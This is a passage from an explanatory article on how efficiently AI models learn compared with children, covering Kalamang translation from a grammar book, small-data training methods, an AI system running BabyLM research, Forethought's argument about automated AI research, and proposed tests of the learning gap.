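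They also tested which part of the book had helped by giving its explanations and examples separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model. The measure used in this test also took account of word order, so these scores are not comparable with the ones above.

| Material given to the model | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations of grammar | 22.6 | 27.5 |
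| The book's example sentences and word pairs | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The example sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book, a word list and 400 more examples | 43.7 | 46.1 |

Although explanations made up about four-fifths of the grammar book, the model did almost as well with only the annotated examples. It evidently wasn't studying grammar as a linguist would, but children don't learn from explanations of grammar either. The experiment still shows that a trained model can gain some use of a new language from a book of about 100,000 words, fewer than an average child hears in a week.

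In the latest work, researchers have trained models to make better use of such books. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, gave a small model with 4 billion parameters dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for various languages, and rewarded it for good translations. They then tested it on languages not included in this training. The model's chrF score for translation into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6. That is far below Gemini's 59.1, but the model was much smaller and received a few relevant excerpts instead of the book.

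Across five unfamiliar languages, including Kalamang, the small model averaged 18 before any extra training and 27 after reinforcement learning. When Šnajdr and colleagues instead trained it to reproduce correct translations, it did better on the languages it had practised, but its average on the unfamiliar ones fell to 9. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught it something general about using reference material. How efficiently a model learns new things therefore depends partly on how developers train it, although a score of 27 still means poor translation.

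How much a model can learn this way also depends on what it already knows, and it may learn quickly mainly when the new material is similar to that. *ConlangBench* (2026) tested models on invented languages and reports higher scores for those built out of real languages than for those invented from scratch. The difference remained after the researchers subtracted the credit a model would get by copying the English. *Translation or Recitation?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in scores for rare languages comes from test sentences that resemble the training data and from earlier exposure to the language.

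### Where learning from little still counts

Rare languages are the clearest example. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and most have too little text for ordinary training. About 1,900 have a grammar book of at least 300 pages, but a grammar book may not be enough. Shaw and colleagues tested models on Kanuri, which almost 10 million people speak in and around Nigeria, and found that they could not translate well from a grammar book without example sentences. The models were better at conveying the meaning than at producing natural Kanuri. Developers also can't rely on turning a grammar book into practice sentences. In *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026), this usually helped with Kalamang but rarely with Mandan, a Native American language.

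AI also needs far more data than people do to learn physical work. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can do complicated, open-ended jobs. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that companies needed at least a thousand times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if one counts the teenager's 16 years of moving about in the world.

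People also learn on the job. A new employee finds out in her first months which customers complain, whose figures to distrust and why the last project failed. Most of this is not written down. A model can hold a book or a long set of notes in its input, as Gemini did with the Kalamang grammar, but this doesn't change its parameters. It starts the next conversation without them unless someone saves the notes or trains it again.

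How much these weaknesses matter in practice depends on cost. Suppose it takes $10 million of expert examples to teach a model a skill. If people use the skill a billion times, the teaching costs one cent per use. If they use it a thousand times, it costs $10,000 per use, and a person who can learn the job in a week will be much cheaper. Inefficient learning may therefore limit AI more through price than through ability, leaving many kinds of unusual work to people even if models surpass them at everything common.

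### Better ways of learning

Some researchers are working on training models with less text. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained models of many sizes on 10 to 100 million words. With so little text, larger models eventually did worse on several tests because they fitted the training sentences too closely. The researchers then built a model that passes each word through the same block of parameters repeatedly, so it can compute for longer without adding parameters that could overfit.

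Trained on about 10 million words, this model averaged 46.2 on three tests of grammar, word prediction and knowledge of concepts, compared with 45.1 for the best ordinary model. With 100 million words of training, a recursive model beat an ordinary model ten times its size on the grammar test but did worse on the other two.

In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an AI system called Qiushi Engine do the research. It read the literature, designed training methods and ran the experiments for the BabyLM track that allows 10 million words. Its second model had the highest overall score on the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026, at 42.25. The best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The leading entries chose the grammatical sentence in 67 to 73% of minimal pairs, but scored only 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would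 score 37.5.

These are gains of about a point or less, and children are ahead by factors of thousands. But Qiushi Engine's work bears on a larger claim in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought argues that AI doesn't need to learn efficiently to do AI research, and that models good enough at this research could discover an efficient learning method that would also work in fields with little data. Learning methods often carry over from one field to another. The program AlphaZero used one method to master both chess and Go, though a network trained on chess is no good at Go.

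Forethought also explains how inefficiency could slow this down. Models understand current AI techniques well partly because people have written millions of tutorials, answers and programs that use them. A technique an AI has just invented has no such literature, so the next model might understand it poorly. Developers could have models write the missing literature, at some cost. Forethought expects this to delay progress without stopping it, but concedes that a lack of data might hold up the earlier step of automating AI research. Qiushi Engine shows that an AI system can already improve learning methods slightly, but not that one can find the large improvement the argument depends on.

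### What would show that the gap binds?

The recent rise in mathematics scores cannot settle whether AI faces such a limit, because a computer can check the answers and models can practise without new human data. Work that has no automatic check and little written record would be a better test. The argument that children's faster learning shows a limit to AI would have strong support if several developers used up the available human text, kept adding computing power and synthetic data, and still saw their scores on fresh tests of such work level off below those of skilled people. A single disappointing model would not be enough, since its developer may have made mistakes in training.

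Developers could also publish how many expert examples their models need to learn each new skill. If the twentieth profession took as many as the first, the models would not be getting better at learning, and the less common professions might never be worth the expense. If the number fell steeply, children's advantage in learning from fewer examples would be shrinking in commercially important work.

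A more direct test could build on the Kalamang experiment. Researchers could give a leading model and a group of adults the same materials for an undocumented language, then let both work with its speakers for three months and correct their mistakes as they went. The model would have an advantage in the first week because it can read the grammar in seconds. The learning gap would limit what AI can reach if the adults kept improving and the model did not, however much its developers spent on notes and retraining.
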